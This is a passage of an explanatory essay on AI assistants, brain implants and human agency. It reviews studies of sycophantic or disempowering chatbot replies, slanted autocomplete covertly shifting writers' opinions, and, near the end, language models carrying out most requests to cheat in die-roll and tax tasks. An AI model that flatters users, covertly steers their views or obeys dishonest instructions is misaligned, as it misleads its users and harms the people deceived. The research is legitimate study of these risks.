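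Anthropic stresses that users were not passively manipulated in these exchanges. They asked "what should I do?" or "am I wrong?", and Claude obliged. The Dutch patient, by contrast, never asked his stimulator for grandiose ideas, and Joel's assistant answered Nadia before he knew she had written. The study covers an ordinary chatbot, so we can learn from it what happens when people hand over their judgement, but very little about what happens when a device acts before they ask.

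### Why users' approval is a poor guide

Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, whether the potential concerned beliefs, value judgements or actions. The share was below average when users showed signs of having actually made a value judgement or taken an action that wasn't their own, but above average when they appeared to have adopted false beliefs.

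Companies use people's ratings to train their assistants. They first train a preference model, a program that predicts which of two replies people would like better, and then adjust the assistant to produce replies that the model scores highly. Suppose a woman asks whether her partner is manipulative. The assistant could say yes and draft a message ending the relationship, or it could ask what happened and what she wants. If most people in her position prefer the first reply, the preference model learns to score such replies higher, and the assistant becomes more likely to write them. She may rate the reply that night and regret the message by the next morning, but the training doesn't take her regret into account.

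Sharma and colleagues tested whether a preference model favors such replies. With a language model's help, they wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, and they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They then used a preference model, which Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies, to choose the best answer from larger and larger sets. The share of disempowering answers among those it chose should have risen with the size of the set if the model favored them, and fallen if it disfavored them. The share barely changed, so this model neither encouraged the problem much nor corrected it.

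The mechanism is plausible, but nobody has shown that it produced the conversations in the study. Companies also train their models on much besides ratings, including written principles. Anthropic reports that its newer models are less sycophantic than its older ones. Sharma and colleagues also consider it possible that users give high ratings simply because they like being told what to do.

In the same feedback data, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Anthropic had recently released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the increase took several months, and Sharma and colleagues do not attribute it to those models. The increase also occurred within the riskiest topics, so a shift toward personal conversations cannot fully explain it. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Or they may have sent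 fewer complaints as the models made fewer obvious mistakes, making personal conversations a larger share of the feedback.

All of this evidence comes from one product, Anthropic's Claude. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Anthropic when they wrote it, and Anthropic's own models did the rating. The results are unflattering to Claude, which is some reason to trust them. Still, Anthropic acknowledges that AI companies' published analyses of their data often answer the companies' own questions rather than those of outside researchers. In a pilot program, it has let three outside institutions design and run studies on Claude data.

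Outside researchers with the same transcripts would still have trouble telling cause from effect. A man who thinks his neighbors are spying on him may have thought so before he opened the chat. To find out whether an assistant changes people's minds, researchers have to randomly assign people to different assistants.

### Writing with an assistant that takes sides

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had a writing assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Without telling these writers, the researchers had instructed the assistant to argue to half of them that social media is good for society, and to the other half that it is bad. They could accept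 a suggestion word by word, ask for a new one, or ignore it.

People whose assistant favored social media were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that social media is good. The critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction. Convenience explains some of this, since people who finished quickly followed the assistant more closely. But those who spent four to six minutes on their posts also tended to argue the assistant's position, and on average the participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion.

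Their opinions shifted as well as their posts. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favorable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Each assistant moved the average answer by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary (*d* = 0.22 for the favorable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one). This is a small effect, but it came from a session of about six minutes.

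Most people didn't notice the slant. Of those who probably agreed with the assistant already, 10% said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who probably disagreed. About a third of the first group and a fifth of the second thought the assistant had influenced their argument.

One weakness of the study is that Jakesch and colleagues did not ask participants for their opinions beforehand. They left this out because stating an opinion can commit a person to it. Instead, they asked afterwards what participants had thought before the task, and even these answers differed slightly depending on the assistant, by 14% of a standard deviation. Some people had apparently begun to misremember their old opinion. This is a problem for anyone who judges a change in themselves by remembering what they used to be like, as nine of the Amsterdam patients did.

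Sterling Williams-Ceci led a follow-up, with Jakesch as a co-author. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in March 2026, reports two experiments with 2,582 people in total, on topics including the death penalty, standardized tests in schools and voting rights for people convicted of felonies. The writers' attitudes again moved toward the assistant's position. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* puts the shift at nearly half a point on a five-point scale, and most participants denied that the assistant had influenced them.

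The shift also appeared among the 30% who accepted none of the suggested text, so checking their essays for borrowed sentences would not have revealed the assistant's influence. Unlike Ana, who sent somebody else's words in support of a value she already held, these writers used their own words to express an opinion the assistant had partly shaped.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation, based on 19 interviews and 1,291 writing sessions. Writers accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they could judge only the ideas on the screen, and the assistant's suggestions were slanted. Suppose a mother is writing about school tests, and every suggestion concerns the stress they cause. She may agree with each one because she has seen her own son lie awake before an exam. Without the assistant, she might also have remembered that a test score once got him into a better class. She passes the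 endorsement test from the previous section, and she is responding to good reasons, but the assistant has filtered which reasons came to mind. The study could not establish cause and effect, although its account fits the experiments' results.

All these researchers deliberately gave their assistants a strong slant to find out what was possible. An ordinary assistant may have no strong view on the death penalty, but it may still favor some subjects or products over others, perhaps by accident. Mor Naaman of Cornell University, one of Jakesch's co-authors, called this kind of influence "the subtlest of manipulations" in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Because millions of people may use the same model, even a small slant could move a whole population in one direction.

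### Whether warnings help

Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports that Williams-Ceci's team tried warning people about the slant before the writing task and after it, but neither warning reduced the shift in their opinions. Williams-Ceci had expected at least one of them to work, because such messages protect people against misinformation.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports more benefit from warnings. In its three experiments, people classified items with help from an AI that made systematic mistakes. In the first two, participants who had learned how often the AI was wrong, or just that it could be wrong, followed it less and made fewer errors. In the third, people given a general warning still accepted wrong suggestions while they had the AI's help, but they were less likely to repeat its mistakes when they later worked alone.

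Warnings also seem to work against a chatbot that argues openly. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) had some participants read a general warning before a chatbot tried to change their views. For *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, researchers told some of 2,144 Americans that ChatGPT's training data favored sources on the other side of politics, and ChatGPT was then less able to persuade them.

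I suspect the difference is that a warning is easier to act on when the argument comes from a chatbot. If a chatbot argues for higher tariffs, we can discount its argument as we would a salesman's. An autocomplete suggestion appears in the middle of our own sentence, so we may react to it before we think of it as an argument. Jakesch and colleagues also mention the theory that people partly infer their opinions from their own behavior. If so, a writer who has just produced a paragraph against the death penalty would need to discount their own paragraph, and a warning about the assistant may not prompt them to do that.

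Suspicion can also lead people to reject good arguments. In the study of the 2,144 Americans, ChatGPT had instructions to stay truthful and to argue for the view most economists hold on questions where the participant disagreed with it. The warning therefore made people less receptive to arguments that may well have been correct. Someone who learned to distrust every suggestion would avoid being misled by an assistant but would get very little help from it.

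### When the assistant speaks first

Autocomplete already acts without a request. In Jakesch's experiment, a suggestion appeared about a second and a half after the writer paused. But the writer had already started writing, whereas an always-on assistant can raise a subject its user was not thinking about. It also knows much more about its user than autocomplete does.

*Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) tested a similar situation, in which the AI opened the conversation with its own ranking of the options and then argued for it. The AI had more influence on participants' decisions when it tailored its argument to their circumstances, even though it offered no new evidence. Participants did not find this version any more trustworthy, competent or correct. Imitating the way they talked made no significant difference.

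This finding probably matters most for assistants that read their users' mail. Personal details can help an assistant find a relevant reason, such as Nadia's move to Chile, but in this experiment they apparently made the same case more persuasive without making it stronger. A company that asked its users how much they trusted the assistant would have missed the effect. The experimenters recommend measuring what people decide before and after they hear from the assistant.

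An AI assistant can speak first without seeming intrusive. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) compared chats started by the AI with chats started by the user while people scrolled through a feed. The AI waited until they had seen about 20 items, then commented on the feed, such as how much of it was about food, and offered some options. Nothing changed until the user clicked. People reported about as much control as when they had started the chat themselves. But feeling in control is limited evidence of authorship, because a user might never have considered a feed full of recipes a problem until the AI mentioned it.

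These studies were short. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* followed 15 programmers for five days. *Having Lunch Now* (Abbas, Wohn and colleagues, 2025) followed 12 people for 14 days as they used an agent that prompted them to plan and reflect. According to *Proactive Systems in HCI and AI* (2026), the field has no standard way to evaluate proactive systems, and researchers often overlook whether users consent to unrequested actions and can control them.

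The longest relevant experiment, reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), lasted 28 days and used an ordinary chatbot. Researchers first asked participants whether they would choose an AI or a human to talk to about personal issues. They then asked them to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes every day. Some were assigned personal topics, some were assigned impersonal ones, and the rest could talk about anything. Support from the AI was better only for people who had chosen it, but preferences shifted even among those who had not.

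None of these studies measured effects over months, and none could have done so for the newest products, since Muse came out only in September 2026. We therefore don't know whether an assistant could gradually turn someone like Joel into a person who stays at home. We can't simply multiply the effect of a six-minute writing task by the number of days in a year, because people may learn to ignore an assistant's slant, or its influence may fade overnight. The influence may also build up, particularly if the assistant treats each choice it has influenced as evidence of what the user likes.

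### Sensible deference

In at least one experiment, an AI had no measurable effect on what people did. For *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), researchers entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some talked it over with ChatGPT, some with another person, and some with nobody. The 572 people in the final sample knew the money was real. They preferred the AI's advice to the human's, but neither kind measurably changed how much they chose to give. This result is consistent with the writing experiments, in which researchers had told the assistant which side to take. A balanced conversation could persuade some people to give more and others to give less, leaving the average unchanged.

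When an assistant does change people's minds, the change may be an improvement, and *DeliberationBench* (2026) proposes a way to check. In a deliberative poll, people learn about an issue and discuss it before giving their opinion. The benchmark compares how people's views on policy proposals change after talking to a language model with how other people's views changed in such polls. An assistant that moves people the same way might be doing roughly what good information and discussion would do. But it could also move them by flattery, so even if the comparison shows that people ended up with sensible views, we would still have to ask whether they reached them by weighing reasons.

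Sharma and colleagues agree that deference is not a problem in itself. Adults follow their doctors' advice for good reasons, and they think even losing a skill need not disempower anyone, as when drivers with GPS forget how to navigate by the stars. They would put safety ahead of independent judgement for someone in acute danger. They also suggest that an assistant that has a record of its user's values might distort the user's choices less than one that has no information about the user. For instance, it could remind Joel that he wanted to see more of his friends.

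The rating scale is harder to apply to always-on assistants. It gives a "severe" rating for actions to a chatbot user who hands over many decisions in several areas of life, but Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic are inviting people to do this with Muse, dots and Duet. Casey Newton's dot dealt with a radio show, a lawyer, a bookkeeper and an insurance broker, and there is no sign that it worked against Newton's values. The scale might therefore flag a large share of satisfied and sensible users along with those who are in trouble.

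Suppose Ana's assistant turned down forty evening invitations in a year. A rater who saw only the refusals would conclude that she had stopped making her own decisions. The rater would also need to see the message in which she told the assistant to keep her evenings free, and to know whether she still wanted that a year later.

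## Can people tell how much of a result was their own doing?

A rater who wanted to know whether Ana's forty refusals were her own could ask her. Researchers often do this, with questions such as "How much control did you have?" The answers are useful only if people can tell how much of a result was their own doing. People judge this fairly well in very simple tasks, but less well when they try to remember, a week later, who contributed what to something they wrote with an AI.

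Ratings of this kind measure the later judgement ("yes, that was my doing"). The immediate feeling is harder to measure, because a person who stops to answer a question about it has already begun to judge. People may also give the answer they think the researcher wants, as *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis* mentions. Psychologists therefore often use an indirect measure called intentional binding, the tendency to perceive a voluntary act and its effect as closer together in time than they were.

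### A key press and a sound

*Decoding time from space* describes the standard experiment. A participant watches a pointer move around a clock face, presses a key, and hears a sound about 250 milliseconds later. She then reports where the pointer was when she pressed the key or when she heard the sound. In baseline trials, she either presses the key and hears no sound, or hears the sound without pressing anything.

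The table gives invented averages for one participant, in milliseconds from the start of the trial.

| | When it happened | When she reports it, if it occurs alone | When she reports it, if the press causes the sound | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key press | 1,000 | 990 | 1,015 | 25 later |
| Sound | 1,250 | 1,265 | 1,215 | 50 earlier |

Binding has pulled the two events 75 milliseconds closer together in her experience. Comparing only the gap she reported (200 milliseconds) with the real one (250) would have given 50, because she misjudges the time of each event slightly even when it occurs alone. *The sense of agency in near and far space* warns against this shortcut. In a quicker version of the experiment, people estimate the length of the gap without using a clock.

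Binding became popular after Patrick Haggard and colleagues reported in 2002 that voluntary movements produced it and involuntary ones did not, which made it look like a direct measure of felt agency. But newer experiments have found about as much binding when nobody intended an action, according to *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception*. People may perceive two events as closer together in time simply because they think one caused the other. In *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency*, people showed similar binding whether they moved with a human partner or a computer, but stronger binding was associated with stronger reported agency only in the human pairs.

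So binding is reasonable evidence that someone perceived a causal link between two events. It is weaker evidence that they felt they were the cause, and it is no evidence of where the decision to press the key came from.

*Forced Yet Free* (Toida, 2026) illustrates this last gap with a magician's trick called a card force. The magician offers a choice of cards while guiding the spectator to a particular one, and in experiments spectators have still felt that they chose freely. They are right that they caused the action, since their own hand took the card, but wrong about how the choice came about. Toida therefore separates agency over a decision from agency over the bodily action and over its outcome.

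### Telling a computer what to do

An always-on assistant adds a step, since the user gives an instruction and the assistant acts on it. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) reports two online experiments with this structure, which measured binding through participants' estimates of time gaps.

In the first, they analyzed the answers of 35 people. Each participant pressed a key and heard a beep. A synthetic voice then named a direction, and a square on the screen moved that way. In half the trials, the participant chose the direction with an arrow key. In the other half, they pressed the space bar and the computer chose at random. Participants underestimated the gap between their key press and the beep, and overestimated the gap between the voice and the square's movement. They did not clearly underestimate or overestimate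 the gap between the beep and the voice. Choosing the direction made no measurable difference to these estimates.

Participants had little reason to care where a square moved, so Didion and colleagues turned the second experiment into a small game and analyzed data from 47 people. A ghost moved left or right and won or lost ten points. There was no beep this time, so the key press triggered the voice directly. Participants underestimated the time between their key press and the voice, but not the time between the voice and the ghost's movement. Again, their estimates were much the same whoever had chosen the direction.

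After sets of 18 trials, participants rated from 0 to 4 how much they had caused the ghost to move. They mostly took credit when they had chosen the direction, but mostly did not when the computer had chosen it, even if the ghost had won points.

Didion and colleagues conclude that people felt agency over the computer's first action but not over the final outcome, yet judged that they had caused the outcome when it was meaningful and their instruction was specific. The ratings are good evidence that a specific instruction matters, but they can't show that the outcome also had to be meaningful, because the first experiment did not ask for ratings. The conclusion about feelings is less well supported, because the last gap ran from the computer's voice to the ghost's movement, neither of which was the participant's own action, and there were no baseline trials in which the participant did nothing.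 Participants may have had some feeling of moving the ghost that this method did not detect.

Still, their ratings were accurate. Pressing an arrow key is a little like Ana telling her assistant to refuse anything after six o'clock, and pressing the space bar is like Joel ticking the box marked "routine". Ana can rightly call her assistant's refusal her own doing, but Joel has less reason to say that about what his assistant did.

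Earlier research found that a computer's help can weaken people's sense of agency. According to Didion and colleagues, Coyle and others reported in 2012 that people kept a sense of agency when a computer assisted them a little, but that heavy assistance lowered it, even when it helped them reach their goals. Another team found something similar in automated air traffic control. But in a recent experiment with 800 people, those who used AI for demanding work did not feel less in control.

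### In control of work that feels less like theirs

In *ChatGPT, what am I missing?*, Ma, Jazmati and colleagues (2026) asked participants to prepare for a negotiation for a fictional aid organization trying to bring food into a refugee camp. Participants had 15 documents and 15 minutes. One group worked without AI, and another had a chatbot. A third group received a finished AI analysis at the start, and a fourth began with an empty template, which the AI filled in as they talked to it.

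Afterwards, participants rated how much they had controlled the process, whether they could choose which suggestions to use, and whether the system had constrained them. These ratings averaged between 5.04 and 5.12 out of 7 in all four groups. Participants also rated whether the preparation felt like their own work and reflected their own reasoning. These ownership ratings were about 0.4 of a standard deviation lower with AI than without it. They were also lower for the finished analysis and the template than for the chatbot. The AI helped participants cover slightly more of the important points in their written answers.

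People who received a complete analysis before they had done any thinking felt as much in control as people who had only the documents. They were not exactly wrong, because they could have ignored the analysis or argued with it. But only 52 of the 481 people who used an assistant ever asked it to check, defend, correct or support a claim, so the control they reported was mostly a freedom to disagree that they didn't use. Small differences between the groups may be unreliable, because fewer than half of the people who entered the study were included in its results and dropout rates differed.

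Control and ownership also diverged in a much smaller study of a proactive tool. *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (Wang and Pushkarna, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind program that makes images, stories and videos. Before it produces anything, it asks the user multiple-choice questions and displays a map of what it has assumed. If asked for a picture of a cat's party, it may add a table or, on its boldest setting, a disco ball. The user can change these assumptions, adjust the style, and review a rewritten version of the request.

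Eight people at the company tried the program for half an hour and rated its effect from 1 (diminished) to 5 (augmented), with 3 meaning no change. Wang and Pushkarna use "authorship" to mean willingness to claim public credit, which is narrower than having a result come from one's own aims and judgement.

| | Agency | Control | Ownership | Willingness to claim credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole program | 4.09 | 3.89 | 3.22 | 2.75 |
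| Clarifying questions | 3.66 | 3.66 | 3.34 | 3.18 |
| Map of assumptions | 3.75 | 3.54 | 3.46 | 3.08 |
| Style settings | 3.29 | 3.43 | 3.29 | 3.04 |
| Reviewing the rewritten request | 3.84 | 3.72 | 3.53 | 3.32 |

Reviewing the request had the highest average rating of any single feature. The clarifying questions were the only feature that all eight people said gave them more agency than their usual AI tools. Four people said the map gave them more agency, and two said it gave them less.

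Half of the participants felt a lot of ownership and the other half felt little, which the averages don't show. One person had picked from the program's options at every step and by the end no longer knew whether the result was what they had originally wanted. Another said that they were the author regardless. The study had eight participants, all colleagues, and no comparison group, so it can't establish that asking questions increases anyone's sense of agency. The first person's complaint is still worth taking seriously because it resembles the position of Brad Smith, who freely chooses his replies from Grok's list but doesn't write the options.

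### Signing what the AI wrote

*The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people who feel that a text isn't theirs say so when they publish it. In July 2022, 30 people each produced four postcards from New York. They wrote one themselves, made one by editing up to 30 words of an AI draft, chose one from three AI texts, and used one AI text unchanged. They then uploaded the postcards to a website and typed in the author's name.

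Participants said the three AI postcards belonged mostly to the AI. Being allowed to edit made them feel more in control but did not significantly increase their sense of ownership. Yet for each kind of AI postcard, only six or seven of the 30 participants mentioned the AI as an author. Most of the others signed their own names.

In a second study, 96 participants each received two finished texts, one supposedly by an AI and one supposedly by a human ghostwriter called Sasha, although GPT-3 had written both. This time, participants chose the author or authors from a menu that included the supposed writer. Seventy-one credited the AI and 79 credited Sasha. The studies differed in other ways too, but it seems that many people will credit an AI when a form lists it as an option.

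The people who signed had just told the researchers that the text belonged to the AI, so they had not necessarily misjudged their share. Some considered the AI a tool, like a word processor, and others thought a friend would be offended to learn that they hadn't written the card themselves. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh, Vassar and colleagues, 2026) cites later work by Wasi and colleagues, who also found that people would claim authorship of AI-generated content they did not feel they owned. They felt less ownership of creative content, such as poems, than of emails.

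Conversely, one person surveyed for *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (Wei, Subbiah and colleagues, 2026) was proud of some AI-assisted work but would have been careful about admitting how they made it, because of the stigma. A signature or disclosure may therefore be better evidence of how people expect readers to react than of who did the work.

Felt ownership seems more informative. Wei and colleagues asked people to describe one AI-assisted task that felt like their own and one that didn't, and 64 described at least one. Most were heavy AI users whom the researchers reached through their own networks. Respondents tended to disown work they had only approved. "I reviewed, I looked, I was in the loop, but I wasn't in charge," one wrote. They felt ownership when they had led the work or rewritten it, even if the AI had done things they couldn't. Two people who couldn't draw felt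 strongly that the books they had illustrated with AI were theirs. Only 42% were sure they could have managed without AI on the task that felt like their own, compared with 63% on the one that didn't.

These people seem to judge ownership by whose aims and decisions shaped the work, which is close to what authorship means. But *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) cites an experiment in which people felt more ownership when they worked an AI's suggestions into their text by hand than when the program inserted them automatically. Doing it by hand may make people read the suggestions more closely, but some of the extra ownership may come from the effort alone, which is a poorer reason to feel it.

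### Remembering who did what

We can't tell from any of these ratings whether people are right, because the researchers did not compare the ratings with an independent measure of each person's share. Bergh and colleagues gave computer science students three programming tasks and analyzed the results of 55 of them. On average, students who had ChatGPT called 45% of the code they submitted their own, while those who had only a search engine said 81%. Both figures could be accurate, but the students with ChatGPT remembered less of the code. Just after the session, 48% of them could accurately recall a line they had submitted, compared with 85% of the others.

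In *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025), 184 people thought of ideas for solving problems such as plastic waste in the ocean, then wrote a sentence about each idea. They did each step sometimes alone and sometimes with a chatbot. About a week later, they saw the ideas and sentences again and said which ones they had produced with AI. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could check how accurately people remembered.

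People were best at remembering the source of their work when they had thought of the idea and written the sentence themselves. They were worse when they had used the AI for both steps, and worst when they had used it for only one. When the AI supplied the idea and the person wrote the sentence, the odds of correctly remembering where the idea came from were 95% lower than for unaided work. For example, someone who is right 19 times out of 20 on unaided work has odds of 19 to 1. Lowering those odds by 95% gives 0.95 to 1, which means being right slightly less than half the time.

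Participants also overestimated how accurately they had remembered, by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences. This matters for always-on assistants because the user and the assistant both contribute to much of the work they do together. A month after the investor meeting, the café owner in Anthropic's demonstration might sincerely remember designing the slide that Duet fixed.

### The same question for people with implants

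Implant users can misjudge their share too, though the evidence comes from interviews and case reports, not from experiments in which the true share was known. The two people with hypomania had not noticed that their mood had changed, and one of the Amsterdam patients thought her new short temper was part of her own personality until her therapist corrected her. By contrast, the man who puzzled over his inappropriate remark knew that he couldn't tell where it came from.

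The people in Zindulka's experiment knew whether they were using a chatbot and later forgot. A patient with a brain implant cannot perceive the current as a separate contributor, so there may be nothing to remember. But a doctor can change the implant's settings and see whether the new behavior goes away. The closest equivalent for an assistant is a log, which can show who wrote a sentence but not whether the assistant helped form the opinion the sentence expresses.

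People can also make the opposite mistake. A patient who was irritable for ordinary reasons could blame the implant, just as someone who regrets a harsh message could blame the chatbot that drafted it.

### What a report of control is worth

Asking people whether they felt in control is still a good way to find out whether they noticed a device overriding them. If a patient says an urge feels like someone else's, or a user says the assistant keeps ignoring instructions, the doctor or company responsible should look into it.

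A high rating is harder to interpret. The spectator with the magician's card would give one, and so might the writers who didn't notice their opinions moving toward their assistant's. A low rating is also inconclusive. Ana was asleep when her assistant refused the committee, so she would have to say she felt no control, but the refusal followed her own rule.

It helps to ask about one thing at a time. Toida points out that "I decided," "I could have chosen something else" and "I was not guided" are different claims. The spectator can sincerely make all three, but the last is about causes that the magician deliberately hid. Similarly, Joel can say with some confidence whether he read Nadia's invitation before the reply went out, and whether he wanted to see her. He is much less able to say whether a year of ready-made refusals has changed what he wants to do on a Saturday night.

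## Who is responsible for what a person and a device do together?

Other people have to decide what to hold Joel responsible for, even if he can't tell how much of a refusal was his own doing. Nadia may wonder whether to be annoyed with him, with the company that made his assistant, or with nobody.

We usually hold people responsible for an act if they had control over it, knew or should have known what they were doing, and could have responded to good reasons against it. A driver whose brakes fail without warning lacks control. A nurse who injects the wrong drug because the factory mislabelled the bottle lacks knowledge. Someone having a psychotic episode may be unable to respond to reasons. But people can also be responsible because of something they did earlier. A drunk driver may have little control when he hits a cyclist, but he had control when he drove to the bar and started drinking.

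A closed-loop device can weaken each condition. An implanted defibrillator shocks the heart when it detects a dangerous rhythm. *The Effects of Closed-Loop Medical Devices on the Autonomy and Accountability* (Kellmeyer, Cochrane et al., 2016) cites studies in which up to 13% of patients received unnecessary shocks because the algorithm had misread their heartbeat. If such a shock makes a man drop a pan of hot oil, he had no control over dropping it. A woman whose seizure device works silently may climb a ladder without knowing that her risk of a seizure has just risen. And the imaginary woman whose self-learning stimulator made her euphoric might know what she was buying but be much less able to act on her reasons for saving the money.

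### Warning the patient

Kellmeyer and colleagues compare two designs for a seizure device. One detects a rising risk and acts without telling the patient. The other also shows her a light that turns from green to yellow to red, so she can get off her bicycle in time.

They argue that without the light, she bears some responsibility for agreeing to the implant but is not accountable for the consequences of any particular seizure. With the light, she has more say over her own safety, but if she ignores a red warning and rides into a pedestrian, she may be morally and legally accountable. The light gives her more autonomy and more responsibility, and not everybody will want both. In interviews that Kellmeyer and colleagues cite, people with epilepsy were less willing to accept a device that noticeably disrupted their routines.

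However, a warning should make her more responsible only if she can act on it. If the light turned yellow ten times a day, she could not reasonably get off her bicycle every time, and the manufacturer would have shifted the blame to her without giving her much control.

If the device misses a seizure and someone gets hurt, it is harder to say who is responsible. Kellmeyer and colleagues list the patient, the programmer, the company and the regulator that approved the device as candidates, and they describe an "accountability gap" that arises when people hand decisions to a system that acts on its own. The gap is widest for devices that learn, because even their engineers cannot fully predict what they will do. Some would say the engineers are still accountable because they decided how much freedom to give the device.

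### "There was a wrong command"

People who use brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) routinely get results they didn't intend, although the stakes are usually low. Kögel, Jox and Friedrich (2020), in *What is it like to use a BCI?*, interviewed nine people with physical impairments who had taken part in BCI research. Two had implanted electrodes, and most of the others wore a cap that recorded brain activity through the scalp. They used their BCIs to paint, write emails, play a racing game or move a robotic arm.

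All eight participants who had managed to operate a BCI felt that they were the ones acting. One of them, called Walter in the study, estimated that his commands worked about 95% of the time. In the other 5%, he said, there was another command, "but still, it was me who was active."

The users were less sure who was responsible for the errors. Walter got cross with himself for not concentrating. Wolfgang also felt responsible, because the computer could not help what it did. But when construction noise distracted him one day, he spoke of "errors" that occurred, not of mistakes he had made. At another point he wondered whether the measurements had been poor or the computer had had too little time. Karl felt responsible for what he did voluntarily, but "not quite" for a system error. Nicole, who had an implant, said the technical team usually had to find a fault in the training, hardware or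 software, "because my brain was doing what it was supposed to do."

Later writers have summarized these interviews in opposite ways. According to *Consent in flux*, users tended to blame themselves when the BCI went wrong. *Understanding Technology, Changing the World*, an editorial, reports that users tend to deny responsibility for failed or harmful actions, whereas respondents to a German survey strongly supported holding users responsible. Both attitudes appear in the interviews, sometimes in the same person. Kögel and colleagues describe uncertainty and note that participants often said "I did" about successes and "there was a wrong command" about failures.

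That habit may be self-serving, but the users' uncertainty is also reasonable. A wrong letter can result from a wandering mind, a noisy signal or a badly trained program, and the user sees the same wrong letter whatever the cause. Searching for the cause doesn't always help, either. Robert found that if he worried about why a command had failed, the next one failed too.

### Can a device violate its user's rights?

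If we can't find a person to blame, we might consider blaming the device. Tesink and colleagues consider this in the case of the euphoric woman. They argue that her consent did not cover what the stimulator did to her. Only a moral agent can violate someone's rights. Flashes of lightning, for example, may trigger a seizure, but they do not wrong anybody. So if the woman's right to control her own mind was violated, a moral agent must have violated it, whether that was a person or the device.

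The designer is one candidate, but has less control over the device as it learns. The doctor implanted and activated the device, but did not choose the new pattern of stimulation and may have found out about it only afterwards. The device itself is the remaining candidate. Tesink and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that a system can be a minimal moral agent without being conscious if it acts without direct control, interacts with its surroundings and adapts to them. They acknowledge that many philosophers set a higher standard.

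Whether the device can violate the woman's rights then depends on whether it is separate from her. If they are two agents, it can wrong her much as another person could. It can't if it has become part of her own agency, because rights normally protect us from others. They may also act together at some times and separately at others. We would then need to know which they were doing when the euphoria began, and nobody has a clear way to find out.

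On the two-agent view, a doctor who learns of the problem and lets it continue may be complicit in the device's wrong. But Tesink and colleagues separate who violated a right from who is responsible, and they do not claim that the device deserves blame.

This separation makes their view easier to accept but less useful to the woman. A stimulator cannot apologize, explain itself or pay back what she spent while she was impulsive. We can also explain what went wrong without treating the stimulator as an agent. Somebody allowed it to stimulate her brain's reward circuitry, although her treatment plan targeted a different system. Tesink and colleagues doubt that such a device could always get a doctor's approval first, because it may have to act within moments. But a fixed limit on where it may stimulate would cause no delay, so we can ask why nobody set one.

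### Cheating through a machine

The people discussed so far wanted their devices to work properly. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) studied people who could profit if a machine gave false reports for them. Participants watched ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point reported, so someone who saw a two and reported a six made four extra cents. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and others instructed a simple program to do it.

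| Who reported, and how | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Entered each number | About 95% |
| A program following rules | Stated what to report for each of the six possible rolls | About 75% |
| A program trained on examples | Chose one of three sets of example reports | About 50% |
| A program with a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

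The first experiment had 597 participants. A second, with 801 participants who could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results. The 15% figure may exaggerate the contrast a little, because the researchers counted any setting short of full accuracy as cheating. But the main findings held when they analyzed the reported numbers instead.

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by people's moral discomfort with lying. To cheat with rules, a person has to write "if the die shows two, report six", which is plainly a lie. With the dial, they can ask for profit and leave the lie to the program. Using the dial does not make them much less responsible, because it gives them control over the result, and "maximize profit" is easy to interpret when profit depends on false reports. In a separate check on the example sets, most people correctly predicted how a program trained on each set would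 behave. The vague instructions probably helped people avoid thinking about the lie without making them unaware of it.

The finding matters for always-on assistants because people mostly give them goals rather than specific instructions. Someone who tells an assistant to claim falsely that a television arrived broken has told it to lie, but someone who says "get my money back, whatever it takes" may get the same false complaint without explicitly asking for it.

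When people wrote their instructions in ordinary language, only about a quarter asked for any cheating, and in the die task they did not clearly ask machines to cheat more than they asked other people to. But the machines obeyed more often. Human assistants carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money, while four language models carried out about 95% in the die task and about 60% in a similar task involving taxes. Those models, among them GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now far out of date, so the figures are weak evidence of how a dot would respond. They do show that a user who replaces a human assistant may lose someone who can refuse a dishonest instruction and make the user reconsider it.

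### Less credit, but as much blame

If an assistant does something well, its user may not get the praise. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, asked 1,802 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore about a fictional blogger called Robin. Robin wrote a post alone, with an ordinary language model, or with one trained on Robin's earlier writing, then skimmed and published it. The post turned out to be full of either useful information or harmful falsehoods. Participants rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved on a scale from 0 to 100.

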